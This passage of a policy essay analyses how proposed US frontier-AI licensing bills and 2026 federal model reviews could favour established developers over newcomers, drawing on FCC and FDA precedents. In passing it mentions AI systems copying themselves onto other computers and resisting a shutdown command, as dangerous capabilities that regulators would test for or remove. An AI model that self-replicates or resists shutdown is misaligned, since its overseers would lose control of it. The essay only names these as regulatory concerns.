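Some established firms also know the reviewers better. According to the James Madison Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI have let the government test their models before release since 2024, through what is now the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In drug approval, companies with many earlier applications waited less, possibly because officials already knew how carefully they worked. Established AI developers could benefit in the same way. A newcomer could once have learned something from the centre's published assessments, but De Mooy writes that, days after the June order, the administration reportedly told the centre to stop issuing them.

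The choice of trusted partners could also help established firms. De Mooy reports that roughly 100 organisations had early access by early August, with no published rules on eligibility. Since developers help choose the partners, a company could propose its own large customers, who would then build their systems around its model before rivals reached them. A small security firm not on the list would have to compete with firms that had been using the model for weeks. The order's stated purpose is to protect critical infrastructure, and another section mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, so the list may include many small organisations, though outsiders cannot tell without the names.

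### Evidence that the largest firms bore the cost

So far the restrictions have fallen on the leading developers. Anthropic lost all use of its two best models for two weeks, and the public could not use Fable for eighteen days. OpenAI had to postpone a planned launch. No smaller American developer is known to have faced either restriction. The senators note that the share price of one Chinese AI company roughly doubled after the controls on Anthropic, which suggests that investors expected competitors to gain. They also warn that customers may choose Chinese models if the government can switch off American ones without notice.

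The reported rules would continue this pattern. They would subject closed models to review only if they had state-of-the-art hacking ability, so the leading companies would be reviewed and a start-up with a weaker closed model would not. US developers of open models would be exempt however capable their models were. The exemption would also cover large companies that make open models, such as Nvidia, but it would let newcomers enter the market without federal review. An administration trying to protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competition would have had little reason to include it.

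Even so, the exemption would not help every newcomer. A company that wants to sell access to a closed model, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, would face review as soon as its model became good enough to threaten their business. It would then be dealing with the government for the first time, under rules its competitors had already discussed with officials. A delay of a few weeks might also hurt it more if it had no older model to sell in the meantime, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI could keep selling theirs.

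The restrictions may also have made the leading companies more interested in a formal system. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes a statement Anthropic made after the June controls, which said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Bills in Congress would put such a review into law. An established firm could support one because it prefers predictable rules to a ninety-minute order, or because it expects to cope with the rules more easily than a newcomer would, and its support alone does not show which.

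Neither of the two cases involved a newcomer, so they cannot show how the review treats newcomers. Researchers could measure the advantage of experienced drug companies only because they had dates for hundreds of applications. De Mooy proposes that the government publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended. Separating first-time developers from repeat ones in those figures would show whether newcomers waited longer, without revealing anything about the tests.

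## The AI licensing bills before Congress

Several proposals to license frontier AI predate the federal review of 2026. The best known was Sam Altman's appeal to Congress in 2023. These earlier proposals already raised the question of whether a company should need permission to build a model or only to release one.

### The proposals of 2023

Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023 that he wanted a new agency to license AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities" and revoke the licences of companies that failed to meet safety standards. The agency would check for particular dangers, such as whether a model could copy itself onto other computers, and independent experts would audit the companies. He also asked the senators not to hold back small companies, researchers and open-source developers. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI was openly advocating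 licences for powerful frontier models at the time.

That July, Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. They considered licences for both deploying and developing frontier models. They gave 10^26 computing operations as an example of a threshold, the same number as in the July 2026 FRONTIER Act.

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee, released a one-page framework for a licensing law. An independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for risky uses such as facial recognition. Licence holders would have to manage risks, test models before deployment and report harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would work under conflict-of-interest rules. The framework set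 no numerical threshold and did not say how long a licence would last.

Congress did not enact any of this, and later bills emphasised government review and testing more. S. 5616 proposed an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and cloud computing. In 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act*, which would create a federal testing programme to give lawmakers evidence about the risks. The bill calls for a plan recommending, among other things, licensing requirements based on the test results. The two senators had wanted to start with licensing in 2023, but they now proposed to test models first and decide on licensing afterwards.

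### Four bills at the end of 2026

By early December 2026 lawmakers had four stronger texts to consider. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Senator Schiff announced the MONITOR Act the next day. Targeted News Service reported both. Representative Trahan had revised her FRONTIER Act. Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders back the fourth text, the Ban Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538).

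The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses. The sponsors would have to reintroduce their bills, perhaps in a different form, once the new Democratic majorities take over.

The table relies on Hashim and colleagues for the MONITOR, SAFE and FRONTIER bills. Its information on the Ban Superintelligence Act comes from *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) and from Sanders and Casar's summary of the September version in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

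| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Revised FRONTIER Act | Ban Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the government controls | Release of an advanced model, which needs approval | Internal and external deployment, with tests beforehand | Dangerous models, which it can block | Work on "advanced" AI, which needs a permit |
| Who evaluates | Independent verification organisations | Government staff inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
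| Standard | Criteria for approval not described | Safety standards set by government | No binding federal safety standards | Rules that the new department would write |
| Official's discretion | Approve or refuse a release | Block a release that seems unacceptably dangerous; limit growth in capabilities or inputs | Block a model as dangerous | Define "advanced" and change the definition over time |

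None of these accounts mentions a maximum number of licences or a ranking of applicants. As described, the MONITOR Act and the Ban Superintelligence Act would create threshold licences, while the other two bills would let officials block a model without requiring every developer to obtain a licence first.

The accounts also mention no formal credit for a company's past record and no expiry date for a licence. Under the MONITOR Act, the approval would apply to a model, so a developer would apply again for each new model instead of renewing an old licence, much as an experienced drug company does with each new drug at the FDA. A permit to work on advanced AI would instead belong to the developer, and the department could decide later whether to let the company keep it. If Congress gave such permits a fixed term, officials would need to decide how much a good safety record should count at renewal.

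The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise due process. The accounts of the other three bills don't mention an appeal. A company could probably sue anyway, because the Administrative Procedure Act lets courts review most final agency decisions unless another law prevents it. But suing may not help much, because a court could take a year to rule that the government had wrongly refused a model, and by then the company's rivals might have released better ones.

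### Government testing and limits on growth

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act stronger than the MONITOR and FRONTIER bills. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they were deployed, even for internal use. A rule that covered only release would let a company use an unapproved model for its own research. This would most benefit a large developer with other products to sell, while a start-up that depended on selling access would have no income until its model was approved.

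The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. If that power extended to models that met every published standard, it would leave a great deal to the Secretary's judgement.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a separate emergency power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", and civil penalties for companies that break the rules. Maloy, the only Republican among the three sponsors, said that developers "ought to be able to show they've done their homework". The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

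Its most unusual provision would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs it uses to develop them. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

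This could affect who is able to compete, even though it does not cap the number of developers. Suppose an established company trains with 100 units of computing power and a newcomer with one, and CAISI lets each double its computing power every year. After three years they have 800 units and eight, so the established company still has 100 times as much. If CAISI set a single ceiling of 200 units for everyone, the established company would have to stop expanding after a year, and the newcomer could catch up in about eight years by doubling annually. Company-by-company limits would also give officials more room than a single published ceiling to treat rivals differently.

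The emergency orders would be available almost immediately, but most of the Act would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the Act's biggest problem, given how quickly AI is advancing. The delay would at least give small companies time to prepare, and CAISI would need time to hire evaluators.

CAISI's capacity matters for competition as well as safety. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's comment on an OpenAI policy blueprint, points out that mandatory evaluation is only as effective as CAISI's staff and tools allow. If the agency has too few evaluators, it must either test some models superficially or make companies wait. If companies have to wait, the agency would have to decide whose models to test first, even though the law did not tell it to rank them. Testing in order of application would be the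 simplest rule, but officials might reasonably want to examine the most capable models first.

### Permits under the Ban Superintelligence Act

The Ban Superintelligence Act would apply earlier in development than the other bills, requiring companies to get a permit before working on advanced AI. They would also have to give the Secretary of Artificial Intelligence complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres. Wilkins reports that the worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years and individual employees could be banned from the industry for ten.

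In September the sponsors had presented the bill mainly as a ban and a pause. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported their plan for the new department. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, the bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence and would pause other advanced AI development until a federal regulator was running with clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their lives and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting a shutdown command. Companies that broke the law could face "the corporate death penalty". The summary does not mention permits, which appear in Wilkins's later account of the bill.

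The effect of Sanders and Casar's bill would depend on where officials draw two lines. A company would need a permit only if its AI counted as "advanced", and could not get one if it counted as superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence to include a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. It does not specify how many domains make a broad range, or whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert. Del Schlangen objects in *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (Reason, 2026) that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

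If Schlangen is right, the Act would hit established developers hardest, since they have the most capable systems. Under a narrower reading of the definition, it could instead hit newcomers hardest. A company already selling an advanced model could presumably keep selling it during the pause, because the Act, as summarized, suspends development but bans deployment only of superintelligence. A newcomer that had not finished its first model would have to stop work until the department opened. That wait could be long, because the summary gives no deadline for the department to be ready.

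A threshold that officials can adjust is useful because a fixed amount of computing power may become a poor guide to danger as developers learn to train models more efficiently. But the Secretary would know which companies were just above or below each possible threshold, which creates a risk of favouritism. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring the Secretary to publish each change in advance, with reasons, as the FCC did when it adopted rules. Wilkins describes the Secretary's authority over the definition as total. He also says it is unclear whether moderate Democrats will support the bill.

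### The FRONTIER Act and private auditors

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a longer bipartisan draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. The draft also covered areas such as the workforce, education and research. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called it the best chance yet for significant federal action, but noted opposition from industry, labour and civil society groups. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's provisions on frontier AI as a separate bill on 23 July, with four more sponsors from both parties.

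The July text would not require developers to hold a licence. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a developer would have to write a safety framework that met minimum requirements, undergo an independent audit every year, and register with an Under Secretary of Commerce. The audit report would be public, with redactions. All frontier developers, including those too small for the heavier duties, would have to publish a report on the capabilities and risks of each new or substantially modified model by the day they deployed it. The bill would also create an emergency power and override some state laws.

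The clearest change since the June draft is that the revised FRONTIER Act leaves stronger state laws in force, as the MONITOR and SAFE bills do. The draft would have blocked state laws aimed at AI model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The revised bill also lacks Obernolte's formal support, though Trahan says the two are still talking. Hashim and colleagues describe it as the least prescriptive of the three bills because it lets the government block a dangerous model but sets no binding federal safety standards.

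Under the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills, private auditors called independent verification organisations would do much of the practical work. Andrew Freedman, a co-founder of the group Fathom, argued in a statement published by Capitol Releases that the technology moves too fast for detailed laws. He wanted "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who would be accountable for real-world outcomes.

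A market for private auditors is hard to create with so few developers. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories, and suggests that at this scale government testers could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing. If three auditors split five developers among them, at least one auditor would have a single client or none. An auditor with a single client would risk its whole income by angering the developer it audited, unless it had other work or the government assigned and paid the auditors.

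Newcomers could have a different problem. An auditor that has examined the same large developer for several years knows its systems and can review the next model quickly. A first-time developer would have to find an auditor with spare capacity and explain its methods from the beginning, and would probably pay more for each model it released. More auditors would help with both problems, but five clients may not provide enough work to support them. The July text required auditors to have an adequate auditing plan to be licensed. If officials treated experience in auditing frontier models as a sign of an adequate plan, new auditors would find it hard to enter the market.

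Developers would also need to know what the auditors were measuring. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" among the terms to be defined. A developer free to choose its auditor would have a reason to hire one with a lenient view of what is acceptable.

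### Size thresholds

A threshold can exempt small developers altogether or give them lighter duties, so the choice of measure matters. The comparison by Hashim and colleagues gives no figures for the current bills, but earlier drafts used different measures. The June draft set a revenue floor of $50 million for frontier developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, and the Washington Examiner also reported a $500 million threshold. The July text that Obernolte introduced in the House counted both revenue and spending on AI.

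The table applies California's $500 million revenue test and the July test to four invented companies that have each trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

| Company | Revenue per year | AI spending over three years | California | July FRONTIER text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-funded start-up | $20 million | $2 billion | Not large | Large |
| Laboratory with no products | None | $3 billion | Not large | Not large |
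| Retailer with a small AI division | $10 billion | $300 million | Large | Not large |
| Leading AI developer | $6 billion | $15 billion | Large | Very large |

The start-up is large under the July text because it took in $60 million over three years, just above the $50 million minimum, and spent more than $1 billion. California's test gives it much more time to grow before the heavier duties begin. But the July text seems better at picking out companies that are serious about frontier AI, since it leaves out the retailer. Neither test covers the laboratory with no sales, which could train a very dangerous model and use it privately.

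The July text counts affiliates, which stops a large company from avoiding the rules by setting up a small subsidiary. But a start-up could take on heavier duties as soon as it came under a large company's control. Much would depend on how regulators decided when an investor had become an affiliate.

Thresholds of this kind put most of the burden on established firms, at least at first. A growing company that crosses one takes on new duties all at once, though the laws could ease the change by phasing them in over a year or two. In a system that requires approval for release, like the MONITOR Act's, a company's size matters less than its model's capability, since it would be strange to exempt a tiny company with an exceptionally dangerous model.

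### The developers' own proposals

The companies have also made proposals. OpenAI's blueprint would require evaluation before release, but the evaluator could not block a model. The blueprint relies instead on liability for severe harms, with no blanket exemption for developers that follow the rules. The Institute for Security and Technology considers liability the hardest part to pin down, because the blueprint states it only as a principle, not as a workable legal standard. The plan would give government much less power over a company that wanted to release a model than Altman's 2023 proposal would have.

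Schiff has welcomed the companies' interest in regulation. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he singled out the idea of placing "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and said Congress should require this of every company.

Anthropic also drafted a bill, which leaked in October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that safety advocates thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that the company promised to revise it. After the export controls in June, Anthropic had its own reasons to care about procedure. Advance notice and a chance to present evidence would protect any developer from a mistaken order, including a start-up that might not survive one. They would also let a company keep a dangerous model running for longer, so a bill could allow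 an immediate order and require a prompt hearing afterwards.

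## Which causes of the FCC result are present in AI licensing

As described so far, the AI bills before Congress would not make developers compete for a limited number of licences, so one reason the FCC favoured existing stations would be absent. The broadcasting and cellular records suggest five other causes, most of which can operate without a contest. The table covers a company's first AI licence and the decision that would follow, which could be whether to renew its permit or approve its next model.

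| Cause of the FCC result | First AI licences | Renewals and later models |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of licences | Absent, unless government limits total computing power or the pace of development | Absent, on the same condition |
| Proven record against promises | Present where officials already know a developer | Present, and stronger |
| Protection of money already spent | Present, because developers have already built and sold models | Present |
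| Vague criteria | Present in the 2026 review; under a new law, depends on the wording | The same |
| Costly proceedings | Depends on the cost of tests and the length of delays | Probably less costly for repeat applicants |
| Industry pressure | Present, but companies disagree | Likely to become more united |

### A fixed number of licences

Every developer that meets the standard gets a threshold licence, so a rival would gain nothing by applying for another developer's licence at renewal. Contests like the one Cowles won in Daytona Beach would therefore not arise.

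Licences can become scarce without any physical limit, though. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to license US airlines, approved no new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline) in 40 years, according to *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), an opinion column in The Alpena News. The sky had room for more airlines, but the law required the board to consider whether the public needed another service, as well as whether the applicant was fit to provide it. Existing airlines could therefore argue that there were already enough. Established AI developers could not make that argument under a law whose only test was whether a model was safe.

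Limits on the industry's total activity would make permission scarce again. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development on 12 September 2026. Their proposals depend on cooperation and, to some extent, on government regulation, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026).

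Suppose a law capped all frontier training at 100 units of computing power a year, and five laboratories already used 20 units each. A newcomer that needed five units could get them only if someone else gave them up. The applications would then be mutually exclusive, and officials would need a way to choose. Dividing the units by past use would be simple but would give the newcomer nothing. When the shares came up for renewal, the five laboratories could also argue that they had built data centres expecting to keep their shares.

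A limit on the pace of training could have the same effect. If an agency allowed four major training runs a year across the whole industry, developers would have to compete for them.

### A proven record against promises

In a renewal hearing, a station could cite years of programmes on the disputed channel, while its challenger could only describe what it would broadcast. No AI developer has a federal licence yet, so no applicant in the first round would have a record as a licence holder. Officials would still know some applicants much better than others, because government testers have examined models from OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. A new company would have a safety plan and a model that few outsiders had used.

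An AI agency could check some promises better than the FCC could, because evaluators can test a finished model before its release, whereas a station had no programmes until it had a channel. A company's record therefore matters less if it needs approval to release a model, since officials can rely mainly on tests of that model. If it needs a permit to begin development, as under the Ban Superintelligence Act, officials can judge only its plans, staff and past conduct, and an established firm has far more past conduct to show.

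As in drug approval, an established firm could benefit from its record with every new model. If permits expired, an agency might adopt something like renewal expectancy. If nobody else wanted the same licence, there would be no challenger to defeat, but the expectancy could still let a holder renew its permit on weaker evidence than a first-time applicant would need.

### How uncertainty favours a known firm

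Suppose an agency requires a safety score of at least 50. Two developers apply, one that the agency knows well and one newcomer, and the agency estimates a score of 60 for both. Assume that the errors in these estimates follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), with a standard deviation of 5 points for the known firm and 15 for the newcomer.

The known firm's estimate is 2 standard deviations above the bar (10 ÷ 5), and the newcomer's is about 0.67 (10 ÷ 15). The chance that the true score is below 50 is therefore about 2 per cent for the known firm and 25 per cent for the newcomer. An agency that accepts a risk of at most 5 per cent would approve the known firm and refuse the newcomer or ask it for more evidence, without ranking the two or wanting to help either.

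The estimated score that each firm needs depends on how much risk the agency accepts:

| Largest risk the agency accepts | Known firm needs | Newcomer needs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 53.4 | 60.1 | 6.7 |
| 10% | 56.4 | 69.2 | 12.8 |
| 5% | 58.2 | 74.7 | 16.5 |
| 1% | 61.6 | 84.9 | 23.3 |

Newcomers' disadvantage grows as the agency becomes more cautious, and officials have an incentive to be cautious. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a 2026 essay against pre-approval, argues that people blame the FDA when a drug causes unexpected harm but not when patients die waiting for an effective one. An AI agency would probably face the same imbalance in blame.

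Familiarity does not help a firm that the agency expects to fall short of the standard. If the agency's estimate for both firms were 45, the newcomer would have a 37 per cent chance of meeting the standard, against 16 per cent for the known firm, because officials would be more certain that the known firm fell short. But a cautious agency would refuse both, so the newcomer's higher chance would rarely get it approved.

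The example also assumes that the agency knows how large its errors are. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, distinguishes risks whose probability people can estimate from dangers nobody has foreseen, and places generative AI in the second group. Carpenter and Ezell raise the same difficulty. An agency might therefore be too confident about a company it knows. Good results from five earlier models are weaker evidence about a sixth if the sixth can do things the others could not.

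### Money already spent

The FCC argued that owners would invest less in their stations if they could lose their licences despite serving the public well. AI developers could make the same argument about far larger sums. *The finances of AI*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimates Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front. Lenders have a stake too, since Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* identified nearly $50 billion of debt financing Anthropic's expansion.

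Delay also costs developers money. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, wrote in June that developers recover a significant part of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up (quoted in Willison 2026). If that period lasted six months, an 18-day shutdown like Fable's would take up a tenth of it. Ball has an interest in the question because he has since joined OpenAI (The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*).

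In broadcasting, this argument mainly protected stations at renewal, because applicants for a vacant channel had usually built nothing yet. Leading AI developers already have data centres, customers and models on sale. They could ask Congress to leave existing models on the market while new ones waited for approval, which would protect established firms in the first round of licensing.

Ending a developer's permit at renewal could be harder than replacing a television station. When the FCC chose a challenger, viewers got a new station on the same channel. If an AI agency closed a developer, its customers would lose the service and nobody would automatically take its place. Refusing a single model would do less damage. The company could still sell older models and use its data centres for other work, whereas WHDH had no such alternative once it lost Channel 5.

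### Vague criteria

The 2026 review has this cause in an extreme form. Ball wrote in *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for approval. Londoño made the same complaint in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group. He opposes drug-style approval for AI but thinks the present system may be worse, because the FDA at least has to decide on technical grounds under an established process.

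A statute could be clearer, but some proposals would be hard to write precisely. One is a pause on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that produces further improvements. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether a company would break such a rule by using a coding agent to improve its training software, or by letting the agent run experiments and pick the best results. Lorica is generally sceptical of new AI regulation, but a regulator would still have to answer these questions.

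Numerical rules reduce officials' discretion but may measure the wrong thing. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics. It almost certainly used too little computing power in training to fall under a 2024 California bill with a threshold of 10^26 operations. They also ask whether a model's total should include failed training runs or the computing used to generate training data. Companies would have a reason to arrange their work around the rules for what counts.

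When a license is first awarded, vague criteria help companies that can ask officials what the criteria mean, as some of the largest developers could in August. At renewal, vague criteria would also make it easier for officials to excuse a familiar company's faults, as the FCC excused WESH-TV's studio move.

### Costly proceedings and the cost of entry

Any fixed cost of obtaining a licence would be hardest to afford for companies with small budgets, and budgets vary enormously. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two Chinese developers that went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Epoch AI gives a comparable figure for Anthropic, based on press reports.

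| Developer | Period | Computing for research and training | A $10 million licensing cost as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 0.2% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | 0.2% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 4.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 7.1% |

The $10 million figure is invented for comparison. Neither Chinese company would have had to give up its research to pay that much, but a $100 million process would have used up most of MiniMax's budget. Repeat applicants would probably pay less per model because they could reuse staff, documents and test methods.

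Competing costs more than a single training run. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to July 2026 to show that the most expensive run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as the run for GPT-4 in 2023. But Denain and Wu found that final runs made up only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing, 12 per cent of Z.ai's and 23 per cent of MiniMax's. Most of the rest went on experiments, data generation and unreleased models.

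A follower may be able to skip some of those experiments because the leaders have shown what works. MiniMax's larger share for final runs is consistent with this, but Z.ai's share is not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to draw a conclusion.

New companies have entered the industry, though none did so cheaply. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and by February 2025 it had released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10^26 operations to train. The company, now called SpaceXAI, probably had the fifth-largest computing supply among frontier developers in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. The Center for American Progress thinks OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead, and names three other American companies developing frontier models, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, none of which is small.

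Epoch AI estimates that five of the largest developers together used somewhat less than half of the world's AI computing supply at the end of 2025. A newcomer with enough money could therefore rent computing power, at least for now. Licensing would add to an entry cost that already runs to hundreds of millions of dollars, and the companies most likely to be affected are those that can raise that much but not several billion.

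### Industry pressure

Broadcasters got much of what they wanted from the FCC in 1970 after a campaign in Congress. AI developers have similar access to officials, and one company's warning has already affected another's product. Sexton (2026) notes in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left group Third Way, that the June controls on Anthropic followed a report from another company that had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The Wall Street Journal traced the controls to talks between Amazon's chief executive and officials. The warning may well have been sincere, and Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, but a small developer would have found it harder to get officials to listen.

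AI companies do not all want the same rules. In July, Nvidia organised an open letter against restricting open-weight models. Masnick (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that OpenAI and Google signed it a few days late and Anthropic did not sign. Broadcasters were more united in 1969 because they all had licences to lose. A licensing law could give AI developers a similar common interest when their licences came up for renewal, even if they disagreed about the rules for awarding the first ones.

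Proposals to slow development could also bring the developers together. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that coordinating on pace would require a waiver from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had already agreed to slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. These statements show that the companies' leaders favour a slower pace, but do not prove an agreement.

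Companies can have honest safety reasons for wanting to slow down and still benefit if their competitors don't catch up. Officials would find it hard to tell the two motives apart, since both lead a company to ask for the same rule.

### The case against licensing

In his Brookings commentary, Tom Wheeler objects to more than the number of licences. He describes how permission to use the airwaves gave companies economic power, which they turned into political power and used to weaken their public obligations. He also expects people to use freely available AI models outside a licensing system as easily as pirate radio stations broadcast without a licence. The FCC once shut down one such station that consisted of a laptop and an ordinary transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. Wheeler still wants a federal AI agency and enforceable standards, but he objects to applying those standards only to a few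 licensed companies.

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that falling costs would make licensing unworkable. They noted that training an image classifier to a given standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019, and estimated that developers could train Falcon, then one of the best open language models, for under $1 million. They thought licensing the most powerful models might gain a few years, but eventually too many people could afford the same capability for government to police them without extraordinary powers.

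They also thought concentration could make AI less safe. If thousands of applications rely on one company's model, a single flaw affects all of them. Licensed companies could also dismiss outside critics as uninformed, which would make the companies' mistakes harder to find. This argument is strongest against their main target, a system that allows only a chosen few to build advanced models, and weaker against a threshold licence that many companies can get.

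Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson argue in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* (R Street Institute, 2023) that regulators of a single industry are the most prone to capture, partly because the agency and the industry both prefer to avoid disruption. Companies that help write the first rules can also gain by raising their rivals' costs.

These arguments apply even if the agency is not corrupt. Officials who lack expertise ask the leading companies for advice, and the resulting rules suit those companies' methods. Newcomers have to spend more to comply, so fewer enter, and the remaining companies gain influence over the next set of rules. Meanwhile, models with the same dangerous abilities become cheap enough for people outside the licensing system to build. The public would then have less competition without much more safety.

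The early stages of this account match what happened in 2026, when officials discussed the review framework with leading companies and left out most smaller ones. The prediction that fewer companies will enter remains untested. The claim about falling costs holds for training a model of fixed ability, but staying at the frontier gets more expensive. If the licensing threshold moved with the frontier, licensing could keep covering the newest dangerous models but would gradually stop covering older abilities.

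### The case for licensing

Defenders of licensing can answer that a licence would do little harm to small firms that could never afford to train a frontier model. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier. They would regulate companies that spend more than a certain amount a year on AI research or computing, though they do not argue for licences in particular. A threshold of $1 billion a year in research computing would have covered OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in 2025, but neither MiniMax nor Z.ai.

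Americans for Prosperity's *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* objects that a promising start-up would have a reason to stay below the licensing threshold. This incentive seems unlikely to stop a company with a real chance of competing at the frontier, where the possible revenue is far larger than any plausible licensing cost. It could matter more to a company just above the threshold that has no such chance.

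A fixed compute threshold may also stop exempting newcomers. Epoch AI extrapolated past trends and projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Lawmakers could raise the threshold over time or base it on spending instead. But if followers can match the leaders at a fraction of the cost, which would help competition, a spending threshold would exempt some small firms whose models are as dangerous as the ones it covers.

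Sexton argues for mandatory review of models that could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack, just as the United States checks cars, medicines and nuclear technology before people use them. He wants the process to be light enough not to deter responsible competitors. He also points out that the White House can already block a release, so rejecting a licensing law would leave developers with unpublished standards and decisions that may depend on their relations with officials.

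Leaving AI unlicensed does not guarantee competition either. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, argue that the government's failure to regulate the markets AI depends on, such as cloud computing and search, has already let a few companies dominate them. They want a new expert agency to deal with this. Abolishing licences would not free a small developer from having to rent its computers from a competitor.

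Some loss of competition could be worth accepting if licensing prevents enough harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that licensing costs the public $5 billion a year through higher prices and slower progress, and that it might prevent a disaster costing $1 trillion. It would be worth the cost if it lowered the yearly chance of that disaster by more than half a percentage point, which would save over $5 billion a year on average. Critics and defenders disagree largely about how much licensing would reduce the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the reduction to be small and temporary because dangerous abilities will spread anyway. Sexton thinks review can catch dangerous models before release, but says the government's testing centre could not do so reliably on its present budget of $15 million a year, and proposes at least $100 million.

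## Award criteria that would reduce the advantage

The rules for awarding licences could weaken several of these causes. The FCC tried some rules of this kind, and the FDA's record suggests others. Each rule limits what officials may consider, so it could also lead them to miss a danger.

A licensing agency has little reason to accept a more dangerous model just to have more developers. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, argues that users may capture most of AI's economic value. A country would then gain mainly by using AI widely, not by lowering the barriers to building advanced models. But users capture that value partly because developers compete on price, so removing incumbent advantages unrelated to safety is still worthwhile.

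### A published pass standard

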